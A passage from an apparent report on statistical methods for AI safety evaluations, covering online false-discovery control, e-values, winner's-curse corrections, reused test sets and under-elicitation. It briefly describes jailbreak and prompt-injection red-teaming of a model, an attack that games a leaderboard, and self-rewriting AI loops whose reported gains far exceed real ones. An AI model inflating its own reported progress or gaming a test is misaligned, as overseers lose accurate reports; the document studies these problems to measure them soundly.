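LORD counts every test against the error budget, as if all the nulls were true. SAFFRON, the method Ramdas and colleagues' paper is named after, is designed to count only tests of true nulls. It uses a threshold λ, usually 0.5, and ignores tests with p-values at or below it. A true null has an even chance of a p-value above 0.5, so the method counts each test above the threshold double. If few p-values exceed 0.5, few nulls are probably true, and the developer can use higher significance levels.

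The table shows what happens if the ten p-values from the earlier sections arrive one at a time. It uses α = 5%, W₀ = 2.5%, λ = 0.5 and γ_j = 6/(π²j²).

| Checkpoint | p-value | Alpha-spending level | LORD level | SAFFRON level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.0304 | 0.0152 | 0.0076 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0076, alarm | 0.0038, alarm | 0.0076, alarm |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0034 | 0.0169, alarm | 0.0152, alarm |
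| 4 | 0.62 | 0.0019 | 0.0351 | 0.0304 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.0012 | 0.0099, alarm | 0.0076, alarm |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.0008 | 0.0351, alarm | 0.0228, alarm |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | 0.0408 | 0.0380 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0129, alarm | 0.0380, alarm |
| 9 | 0.041 | 0.0004 | 0.0370 | 0.0532, alarm |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.0003 | 0.0117 | 0.0684, alarm |

At checkpoint 3, for example, LORD has 0.0169, made up of 0.0017 left from the starting budget and 0.0152 from the alarm at checkpoint 2. Alpha-spending raises one alarm, LORD five and SAFFRON seven. BH, which uses all ten p-values together, raises six. SAFFRON's last two levels are above 5% because only one of the ten p-values exceeded 0.5, so the method has used little of the budget it gained.

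The order in which p-values arrive matters a great deal. If the same p-values arrive from largest to smallest, alpha-spending and LORD raise no alarms, and SAFFRON raises one, at the last checkpoint. This is a serious weakness if a hazard develops late in training, after many harmless checkpoints have used up the budget.

The proofs that LORD and SAFFRON control the FDR assume independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to positive dependence between nearby tests, which suits neighbouring checkpoints. The extension doesn't apply when a developer reuses the same prompts or reference scores throughout training, because every test then depends on every other. Using new prompts for each checkpoint, and rerunning the reference model on them, reduces this dependence. Alpha-spending is better for clearing checkpoints for release because it controls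 the FWER.

### Looking at results before a test is finished

The developer may also look at a single test several times as results come in, and stop as soon as p falls below 5%. Each extra look raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose two variants are equally hazardous and the developer compares them with a two-sided test after every equal batch of prompts. With normal errors, the chance of a false finding is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a developer that keeps looking forever is certain to find a significant difference eventually.

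E-values avoid this. An e-value is a nonnegative number E whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. Large values are evidence against the null. An e-value is like the money a gambler holds after betting £1 against the null at fair odds, where no strategy makes a profit on average if the null is true.

For a hazard with a 2% limit, the developer can bet that the true rate is 4%. Each failure multiplies its money by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each prompt without a failure multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. After n prompts and k failures, the developer has

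E_n = 2^k × (0.96/0.98)^(n−k).

If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates the developer loses money on average. A series of e-values like this, which remains valid whenever the developer stops testing, is called an e-process. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), a test that multiplies likelihood ratios in this way is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without the boundary for accepting the null.

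The developer raises an alarm if E_n ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level. If the null is true, the chance of this ever happening, even in an endless test, is at most α by Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching £20, which happens with probability P. The average amount held is then at least £20 × P. A fair game cannot raise the average above the initial £1, so P is at most 1/20.

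With this freedom, an alarm at 500 prompts requires more failures. The fixed test needs 16, but 16 failures in 500 give an e-value of only 3.0, and an alarm at that point needs 19. However, the developer can stop early on a very hazardous variant and continue testing a doubtful one. A variant with a 6% hazard rate triggers an alarm after 135 to 166 prompts on average, and one with a 4% rate after 378 to 465.

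A poorly chosen bet can require far more prompts. If the true rate is 3%, the same bet takes roughly 4,000 prompts on average to raise an alarm. Below about 2.9%, the money tends to shrink, so the test may never raise one. Zhou and colleagues let the bet adapt by replacing the fixed alternative with an estimate from the earlier results. The test remains valid as long as the developer sets each bet before seeing the next result.

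An e-process also lets the developer continue after a disappointing safety test without invalidating the result. Suppose the null is that the hazard rate is 1% or more, and the developer bets that it is 0.1%. Each clean prompt multiplies the developer's money by 0.999/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. A variant passes when the money reaches 20 times the starting amount, which takes 332 clean prompts, compared with 299 in the fixed test described earlier. A single failure ends the fixed test, but the e-process can continue, and the variant passes at 587 prompts if it has no second failure. A variant with a true rate of 0.1% passes after about 445 prompts on average, whereas it would fail the fixed test 26% of the time. If the developer tests 20 variants and will release any that passes, the money bet on each must reach 400 times the starting amount instead of 20.

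E-processes can also be used to build a confidence sequence, a series of error bars that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds one by running a separate e-process against every candidate value of a model's score and keeping the values whose e-process is still below 1/α. With probability at least 1 − α, the true value stays inside the interval at every moment, so the developer can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

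A simple version spreads the bet evenly over all possible hazard rates. After n prompts, its interval contains every rate that gives the observed number of failures a probability above α/(n+1). With 10 failures in 500 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45% to 5.3%. An ordinary interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%, but it is valid only if the developer fixed the number of prompts in advance.

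Ordinary tests do worst when monitoring has no planned end. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied how to detect changes in an LLM judge, such as an unannounced update by its provider. A developer that compares checkpoints over several months could mistake such a change for a change in its own model. Li kept 200 items with human scores and had the current judge rescore one of them after every fifth new item. A change in the gap between judge and human scores on these items can only come from the judge.

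In 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed, a standard test repeated at each new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An e-process with a 10% error limit raised a false alarm in about 3%. On the first dataset, the judge could become harsher or more lenient on each of five scoring criteria, so Li used ten e-processes and applied Bonferroni's correction by raising the threshold from 10 to 100. When Li replaced the judge with a different model from the same developer, the method detected the change in all 60 streams on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. Detection typically took about 500 items, so the protection against false alarms came with a considerable delay.

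Developers can use the same principle to stop a single task that is going wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a 2025 method in which a second model scores each step of an AI agent's work. The e-process is the probability of the scores so far among unsuccessful runs, divided by their probability among successful ones. E-valuator raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which limits false alarms on runs that would have succeeded, provided the developer has estimated both probabilities well.

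### Combining e-values across variants

Averages of e-values are valid whatever the dependence between them. If every null is true, each of m e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even for strongly correlated quantities. Hence

E[(E₁ + … + E_m)/m] ≤ (1 + … + 1)/m = 1.

Averaging e-values is useful for snapshots that share weights and prompts. Suppose each of twenty snapshots has an e-value of 25. Their average is also 25, which exceeds 20, so the developer can conclude at the 5% level that at least one snapshot is over the limit. The developer cannot say which one, because that would require an e-value of 400 under Bonferroni's correction. The product of the twenty e-values would be enormous but meaningless here, because multiplying e-values requires independence or a sequence of bets in which each is fair given everything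 before it.

To name variants while controlling the FDR, the developer can use e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values (Wang and Ramdas, 2020, *False discovery rate control with e-values*). The developer sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and compares the k-th with the cut-off m/(kq), where q is the target FDR. The last e-value in this order to reach its cut-off is a finding, and so are all the larger ones.

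With ten variants and q = 5%, the cut-offs are 200, 100, 66.7, 50, 40 and so on. If the e-values are 310, 120, 70, 45, 41 and five below 15, the fifth, 41, is the last to meet its cut-off. The developer therefore makes five findings, including the variant with 45, which was below its own cut-off of 50.

The proof is shorter than BH's. If there are k findings and a true null is among them, it adds 1/k to the false share. Its e-value E is then at least m/(kq), which rearranges to 1/k ≤ qE/m. Since E averages at most 1, the null adds at most q/m on average, and all the true nulls together add at most q. The proof works however the variants' e-values are related to one another. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that the guarantee also holds when the developer applies e-BH to running e-processes and chooses when to stop based on the data.

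The weakness of e-BH is low power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the true FDR is often far below the target, which means the method is missing real effects. The loss of power is especially large if the developer converts p-values to e-values. One standard conversion is E = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. At κ = 0.5, the smallest of the ten p-values, 0.0008, becomes an e-value of only 17.7. For any choice of κ, e-BH at 5% finds nothing among the ten snapshots, while BH finds six.

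In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had AI systems look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without statistical tests, at least 40% of the reported patterns were false for every method they tried, and for some methods nearly all were. They then used half of their queries to find candidate patterns and the other half to test them on new queries, applying e-BH with a 10% FDR target. The FDR fell to around the target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. No list of a model's true patterns exists, so the researchers estimated these figures by retesting each reported pattern with 100 more queries.

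Part of the loss came from having to fix the maximum number of candidates in advance, since a larger maximum raises every cut-off. The paper's own method, DISCO, corrects only for the number of patterns it actually tests. In each round it picks a pattern, runs a batch of queries and multiplies the new e-value into that pattern's running total. It stops testing a pattern once the total reaches 50 or after three batches. In the standard version, the part of the system that picks patterns receives only a coarse category for each total, never the model's responses, so that later choices don't bias the result. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same FDR target, but its guarantee has an additional chance of failing, which averaged about 3% in these experiments.

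### When a fixed plan is better

If the developer knows how many prompts it will run and needs no answer before the end, a fixed test is more powerful. With 500 prompts, the fixed test detects a 4% hazard rate 85% of the time. The e-process above ends with an e-value of 20 or more only 62% of the time, though some of the other runs may have passed 20 earlier. That loss of power is rarely justified for large automated tests that finish overnight. A few scheduled looks are also simple to handle with Bonferroni's correction, since five looks at 1% each keep the total error below 5%.

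A fixed test can stop early without changing its error rate if the remaining results cannot change the decision. In the second stage of the screen, a cell with a 5% hazard rate reaches its sixteenth failure after about 320 prompts on average, and the other 280 are unnecessary. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, used this idea to check whether an updated checkpoint was better than the one already selected. Their test always reached the same decision as the full test and skipped up to 71.4% of the budget on updates that made the model worse. Stopping when the final result is only very likely can raise the error rate. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) recounts that if the developer declares a finding once the probability of a finding, calculated under the null, exceeds γ, the error rate can rise to α/γ, or 5.6% for α = 5% and γ = 90%.

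Other flexible designs save money but don't offer the same protection. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian estimate becomes precise enough. In nine experiments, it cut 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials and changed the average score very little. The tool guarantees that the interval will be narrow, but not that it will contain the true value at the stated rate. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time. Because a model that has not yet succeeded at a dangerous task may still succeed occasionally, the tool requires much more precision when the success rate is below 1%. The lowest success rate in the nine experiments was about 5%, so they did not trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

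Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always help. Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' results to pick the most informative questions for a new model, but found that picking questions at random sometimes narrowed the confidence sequence faster.

Adaptive tests are most valuable when each result is expensive, as when experts must grade long answers. Zhou and colleagues simulated audits of a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and across their experiments such audits sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. In tests on science questions, the e-process limited false alarms, but less capable auditors with fixed plans often passed models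 with a real weakness because their tests did not focus on the weak areas.

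## Reporting a score for the version that won the selection

A developer that has chosen a variant usually wants to publish a hazard rate for it. The score that led to the variant's selection is too favourable because of the winner's curse. Several methods give a better estimate, with different trade-offs.

### The winning score and what users will meet

Suppose twenty variants have true hazard rates that average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the developer runs each on 500 prompts. If the sampling errors are normal and independent, the lowest observed rate will average about 0.5%, and that variant's true rate will average about 1.4%. This is better than the 2% average for a variant picked at random, but users will see nearly three times as many failures as the winning score suggests.

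Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define the more useful quantity for automated prompt search, in which a program called a tuner tries many prompts and returns one. They ask how well the returned prompt would do on new items, averaged over repetitions of the whole search. If D is the sample of items used in the search and B is the search budget, this is

θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))],

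where â(B; D) is the prompt that the tuner returns, W is a new item, and μ(W, a) is the expected score of prompt a on that item.

This average describes the procedure of searching and then deploying what the search returns, so it is the right figure for a claim that a certain kind of prompt search makes models safer. A customer about to use one particular variant needs that variant's hazard rate on fresh data, which may be higher or lower than the average.

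### Confirming the winner on new items

The simplest remedy is for the developer to run the winner on a confirmation set of prompts that played no part in choosing it, and report that result. Selecting among the twenty variants took 10,000 prompts. Running the winner on another 2,000 would increase the total by a fifth and estimate its hazard rate with a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) proposes a similar sequence of exploring prompts, selecting one and then evaluating it.

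A developer that can't get new prompts has to hold back some of its existing ones. If it selects on 250 prompts and confirms on the other 250, the true hazard rate of the selected variant rises from 1.42% to 1.54% on average, because noisier scores lead to worse choices. The loss can be much larger. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated a US experiment that tried job training at 13 sites. Choosing the best site on only half of the data reduced the true benefit of the chosen site by $514 per person, or more than a quarter.

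A confirmation set works only once. If the winner fails and the developer tests the runner-up and then the third-best variant, it is again testing until one passes, so it needs a stricter significance level even if it uses new prompts each time. If it reuses the same prompts, they also become part of the selection, and the score of whichever variant passes is biased again.

### Averaging over many splits

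The result of a single split depends on which items happen to land in which half. SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, averages over many splits instead. It starts after the tuner has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the prompts that the tuner found, and take a pool of test items that the tuner did not use.
2. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Calculate each prompt's average score s on the scoring half, and give it a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), so that better prompts get more weight. The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour the best prompt.
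4. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten splits and average the results.
6. For the error bar, estimate how much each item contributed to the result, both directly through the held-out scores and indirectly by changing the weights. Then multiply the items' contributions by random numbers, add them up, and repeat 2,000 times to see how much the total varies.

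The last step takes little compute because it doesn't rerun the tuner or the model, but it requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. If the developer instead picks the top prompt in each split, a single item can change which prompt is picked. In a simulation of this approach with near-ties, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used two tuners, random search and DSPy (a toolkit for optimising prompts), and four search budgets, which gives 44 combinations of model and budget for each subject and tuner. For each combination, they compared the reported score with a reference value and checked whether the score led to the right conclusion about whether the tuned system was better than the default. In the table, the first number is the average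 difference from the reference in percentage points, and the second is the number of right conclusions out of 44.

| Reported figure | Math, random search | Math, DSPy | Law, random search | Law, DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | +3.06; 21 | +1.43; 33 | +1.90; 15 | +1.01; 40 |
| Winner of one half, scored on the other | +1.48; 35 | −0.37; 31 | +1.73; 20 | +0.43; 35 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | +2.25; 29 | +0.67; 39 | +1.17; 27 | +0.08; 40 |
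| SIREN | −0.01; 42 | −0.05; 43 | +0.08; 42 | −0.20; 40 |

These results look better for SIREN than they are, because the reference value is computed with SIREN's own soft weighting, over 100,000 random splits of the same table of scores. SIREN's closeness to that value mainly shows that ten splits are enough to approximate 100,000.

The soft rule is also very different from deploying the best prompt. The main experiments used τ = 1, and scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are nearly equal. If nine prompts score 30% and a tenth scores 35%, the tenth gets a weight of 10.5% and the others 9.9% each. The soft rule's score is then 30.5%, but deploying the tenth prompt would give 35%. Much of the 3.06-point gap may therefore be the real difference between the best prompt on the shortlist and a typical one.

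An appendix compares each method with a target based on its own rule. Across all 176 combinations, the best score is off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both give the right direction 165 times. But this comparison can't show that the best-score method is reliable either, because it uses each prompt's average in the observed table as its true quality, including any luck in that table.

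The evidence of bias is clearest in a simulation where all candidates are equally good, since the best candidate is then no better than the typical one. With 50 candidates and 500 items, the best score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value 49.3% of the time. Every interval that missed was too high. The intervals were wider than the scatter of the winning scores required, so they missed because they were centred too high. SIREN's intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

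Zhang and colleagues also reran a complete search ten times with one model. The prompts the tuner returned averaged 35.2% on new items. SIREN had estimated 35.0% from a single run, but the uncertainty was too large to show that the two figures agree to within a point. For a single release, a confirmation set is easier to interpret because it scores the variant that users will get. SIREN is more useful for comparing tuned systems when items are scarce, provided the developer would deploy something close to its soft rule.

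### Correcting the winning score without new data

Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's score using only the scores and their standard errors, so an outsider could apply their method to published results. Take a variant that won with an observed hazard rate x, when the runner-up had r. Because it won, its score must have been below r. Among cases in which this variant wins, its score therefore follows a normal curve with everything above r cut off. The corrected estimate is the true rate μ that would put x exactly in the middle of this truncated curve:

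Φ((x − μ)/σ) / Φ((r − μ)/σ) = 1/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard error. Replacing 1/2 with 2.5% and 97.5% gives the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose the winner has 5 failures in 500 prompts, a rate of 1.0%, and σ is 0.63 points. An ordinary interval would have an upper limit of 2.2%. If the runner-up had 9 failures, the corrected estimate is 1.1% and the upper limit is 3.0%. If the runner-up had 6 failures, the estimate rises to 2.2% and the upper limit exceeds 8%. A narrow win is weak evidence about the winner's true failure rate because many different rates could have produced it. In an exact tie, the interval has no upper limit.

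*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a rule with the same strictness. For independent tests, the conditional method rejects the winner's null only if its p-value is below α times the smallest of the other p-values. Among the ten snapshots compared earlier with a released model, the two smallest p-values were 0.0008 and 0.004. If those tests were independent, the winner would need a p-value below 0.0002 at α = 0.05, so the conditional method would reject no nulls, whereas Holm's method rejected three.

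Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid in most cases. It first builds an interval wide enough to hold for every variant at once, with an error rate of 0.5%, and then applies the conditional correction inside it. For twenty independent variants, this stops the interval given above from extending past 3.3%. However, the 95% guarantee then holds on average across the possible winners and may fail for a particular one. That is good enough for a developer that would publish a figure whichever variant won. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) found that the hybrid intervals were shorter on average than those of a newer method in every setting it simulated.

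Correcting for the winner's curse can also leave a result almost unchanged, as it did in the job-training experiment. Only San Jose, one of the 13 sites, had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the US government copied the programme at 12 other sites, earnings there fell slightly. San Jose had won by so much that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3, even though ordinary 95% intervals for the winning site contained the true effect only about 80% of the time in simulations based on the experiment. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme really did work better in San Jose than elsewhere, though they had to reconstruct the standard errors from incomplete records.

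In a second application, they chose neighbourhoods in 50 US areas by the adult incomes of children from poor families who grew up there. The chosen neighbourhoods seemed to raise a child's later income by 12.3 percentile points on average. The hybrid method reduced this estimate to 10.3 and the fully conditional method reduced it to 8.2. The average interval was 1.1 points wide before correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the fully conditional method, which is too wide to be much use.

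Partial pooling reduced the bias, but its intervals contained the true value anywhere from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. It did worse on average where the true effects were further from a normal distribution.

### Limiting what a reused test set reveals

All of these methods deal with a single selection. But developers often use the same test items for months, and each result influences the next variant they build. This adaptive reuse can inflate the winner's score more than choosing the best of a fixed list does.

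Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much selection can inflate a score by describing an attack on a machine-learning contest. A contestant submits random yes/no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 61%, although they would do no better than chance on any other questions. The bias grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. For a fixed list of k candidates, it grows only in proportion to √(ln k / n).

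Their remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. When a new submission arrives, the organiser calculates its error rate on the hidden items. If that beats the best published rate by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old one. Contestants therefore can't use small lucky improvements to guide their next submissions. With k submissions and n hidden items, the error in the published rate grows only with the logarithm of k, at worst in proportion to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

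The Ladder's guarantee is too weak for small safety tests. For 100 submissions and 500 items, the proven bound allows an error of about 40 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would require roughly 40 million items. The Ladder is far more accurate in practice, but a developer could not cite the theorem to support a claimed hazard rate of 1%. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items required also rises in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so five teams that each get their own Ladder scores need about five times as many items.

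A related method is the reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst can explore a training set freely, but only an algorithm called Thresholdout can read the holdout set. When the analyst asks for a value, such as a variant's average score, the algorithm computes it on both sets. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these holdout answers, it stops answering any questions. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

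If an AI developer used either method, the team building the model would never see the hidden items or the model's failures on them. This is a real drawback, because reading failed transcripts is one of the best ways to find out what is wrong. A developer could keep one set of prompts to learn from and use a Ladder to report scores on another, hidden set.

### When the winner's luck counts against its successor

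After picking a snapshot, a developer often trains it further and checks whether the updated version is better. The cautious approach is to discard the items used to pick the snapshot and test both versions on new ones. Chen and Li prove that under certain conditions the developer can keep the old items without raising the risk of adopting an update that is no better.

An update's measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's. Since the incumbent won a selection, its score on the old items is probably too high, which makes the measured gain too small. In one set of experiments, the incumbents' scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high, and the updates' gains measured on the old items were 1.1 to 1.8 points too small.

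A bias in the right direction on average does not guarantee an error rate, so Chen and Li use an exact test. An item is a repair if the incumbent failed it and the update succeeds, and a regression if the reverse happens. With b repairs and c regressions, the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Fifteen repairs and five regressions give a p-value of 2.1%, which is low enough to adopt the update at the 5% level.

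The proof uses the items on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the update is no better than the incumbent, each of these items is a repair with probability at most one half, before taking the selection into account. The incumbent got every regression item right, which helped it win, and every repair item wrong. Given that the incumbent won, a large number of repairs is therefore less likely, so the false-upgrade rate stays at or below 5%. This holds however strongly the candidates' results are correlated on each item.

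The most important condition is that the developer fixes the update's training recipe, data and random seed before seeing any results on the selection items. A developer who reads the incumbent's failures and trains on similar prompts will repair those failures whether or not the model has improved in general. The theorem also requires independent items, the same pass/fail scoring in both rounds, and an incumbent chosen only because it scored highest. Any new items must come from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee covers one update, so errors can still build up over a series of updates.

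Reusing the old items saves model runs because the developer already has the incumbent's results on them. With a budget of 256 runs, the developer can make 256 paired comparisons on old items but only 128 on new ones. Chen and Li tested whether reusing old items leads to better decisions, using a mixture of good updates and deliberately harmful ones. The combined method in the table uses the old items and adds new ones if the budget allows.

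| Test | Good updates adopted | Harmful updates adopted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' messages, combined method | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 79.0% |
| Sorting bank customers' messages, new items only | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 78.8% |
| Inflecting words, combined method | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 62.0% |
| Inflecting words, new items only | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 62.3% |

The one "harmful" update that the combined method adopted improved accuracy on separate test items. Neither experiment shows an advantage in accuracy, because most of the good updates were so much better that either test could detect them. In an earlier set of 112 updates, all of them improvements, the combined method adopted 99 and the test on new items adopted 86. But Chen and Li strengthened the comparison method for part of that set after the fact, so this result is weaker evidence.

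In safety tests, the result guards against falsely claiming that an update is safer than its predecessor. It does not guard against publishing a hazard rate that is too low, and it makes warnings that an update is less safe less reliable. Suppose the incumbent won with 5 failures in 500 prompts when its true failure rate would produce about 10. An equally safe update with independent errors will probably fail about 10 times on the same prompts, so it will seem to have doubled the hazard rate. Before treating such a rise as a regression, the developer should run both versions on new prompts.

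### Loops that select again in every generation

Some AI systems now improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it on a small set of items, and keeping it if the score goes up. Each generation adds another round of selection, usually on the same items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how this affects the reported progress.

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each generation, the model wrote four new versions of the instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang ran loops with 16, 64 and 256 selection items, eight times each, and measured true accuracy on 600 separate items. They drew the examples of failures shown to the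 model from another pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the measurement. They wrote down the design and hypotheses before the first run.

The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. On Banking77, the average reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, but true accuracy ended 0.6 points below that of the original instruction.

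Most of the real progress came early. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace, depending on the model and task, so later generations mostly added chances to accept a version that was no better but scored higher by luck. The incumbent's own lucky score gave some protection, as in Chen and Li's theorem. With 16 items, changes accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while a model based on new items in every round predicted 9.7. The errors still added up because luck in each accepted change inflated the final score.

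The overstatement also appears when the starting instruction is already good and leaves little room for improvement. The table gives average gains in percentage points for a loop using a newer Qwen model and for GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser. "Reported" is the gain on the selection items, and "real" is the gain on the 600 separate items.

| Method and task | 16 items: reported | 16 items: real | 256 items: reported | 256 items: real |
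|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Self-rewriting loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

These figures concern the scores that GEPA uses to choose among prompts. Its developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so the table does not contradict those gains.

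Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help. Requiring a significant improvement at the 5% level lowered true accuracy on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, because it rejected many good rewrites. Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half gave a result 1.6 points lower than keeping the version with the best score, a difference that could be due to chance. With 16 items, each step gets eight. More selection items produced better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on GSM8K.

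A separate audit did help. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that the loop never used for selection, at about a tenth of the loop's cost. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so confirming a small improvement takes several hundred items.

### Whether heavy reuse does much harm in practice

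Older evidence from machine learning is more reassuring. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed much the same, and gains on the old images carried over to the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that adaptive reuse had done little harm. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in many machine-learning competitions on Kaggle and also found little overfitting.

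Blum and Hardt had seen the same thing in one Kaggle contest on judging photo quality. After 1,785 submissions, the public scores, based on 3,600 items, differed from the private ones by no more than chance would explain. They suggest this is because contestants who use the test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

The size of the test explains much of the contrast with Hu and Tang's loops. If 1,000 models all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the best would score about 0.6 points above its true accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 6.3 points above it on 500 items. In the loops, most of the overstatement likewise disappeared when the selection set grew from 16 items to 256. Many safety tests are much closer in size to the loops' selection sets than to ImageNet, especially when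 experts have to write the prompts or grade the answers.

Safety teams also get more information from each test than contestants, who see one number. A safety team may read every failed conversation and train the next snapshot on similar ones. The image studies provide little evidence about this kind of reuse.

The image studies found that reused tests still rank models in roughly the right order, which is enough for choosing between two snapshots. But a safety limit applies to the hazard rate itself, and the scores in those studies fell on new data. A developer that has reused its prompts for months may therefore pick the safer variant but be wrong about whether it is safe enough. Checking this requires new prompts, and estimating a hazard rate near 2% to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 4,900 of them.

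## What the highest score over snapshots and elicitation attempts shows

A test for dangerous abilities is meant to find out what a determined user could get from a model, so the best result matters more than the average. Someone who wants a working exploit (a program that breaks into a computer through a software flaw) can try many prompts, repeat each one hundreds of times and throw away the failures. One success in 50 attempts is enough to give that person the exploit. A developer choosing a version to release, by contrast, needs to know how that version usually behaves.

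OpenAI used this standard in some of its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra. An automated attacker got n attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Small differences per attempt become large under this rule. In a separate test of prompt injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 98% of the time at the first rate and 19% of the time at the second. Both figures would be lower for an attacker who repeats a single attack, because some attacks never work.

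### Missing an ability through too few attempts

Under-elicitation means failing to draw out an ability the model has. If a method succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1−p)^n.

| Success rate per try | Seen in 10 tries | Seen in 150 tries | Seen in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% |
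| 0.5% | 5% | 53% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 63% |

If a method elicits an ability on 2% of tries, a developer that tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. If the developer then reports that the model lacks the ability, it gives false reassurance. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 3/p tries, where p is the success rate per try. The exact number for a 2% success rate is 149.

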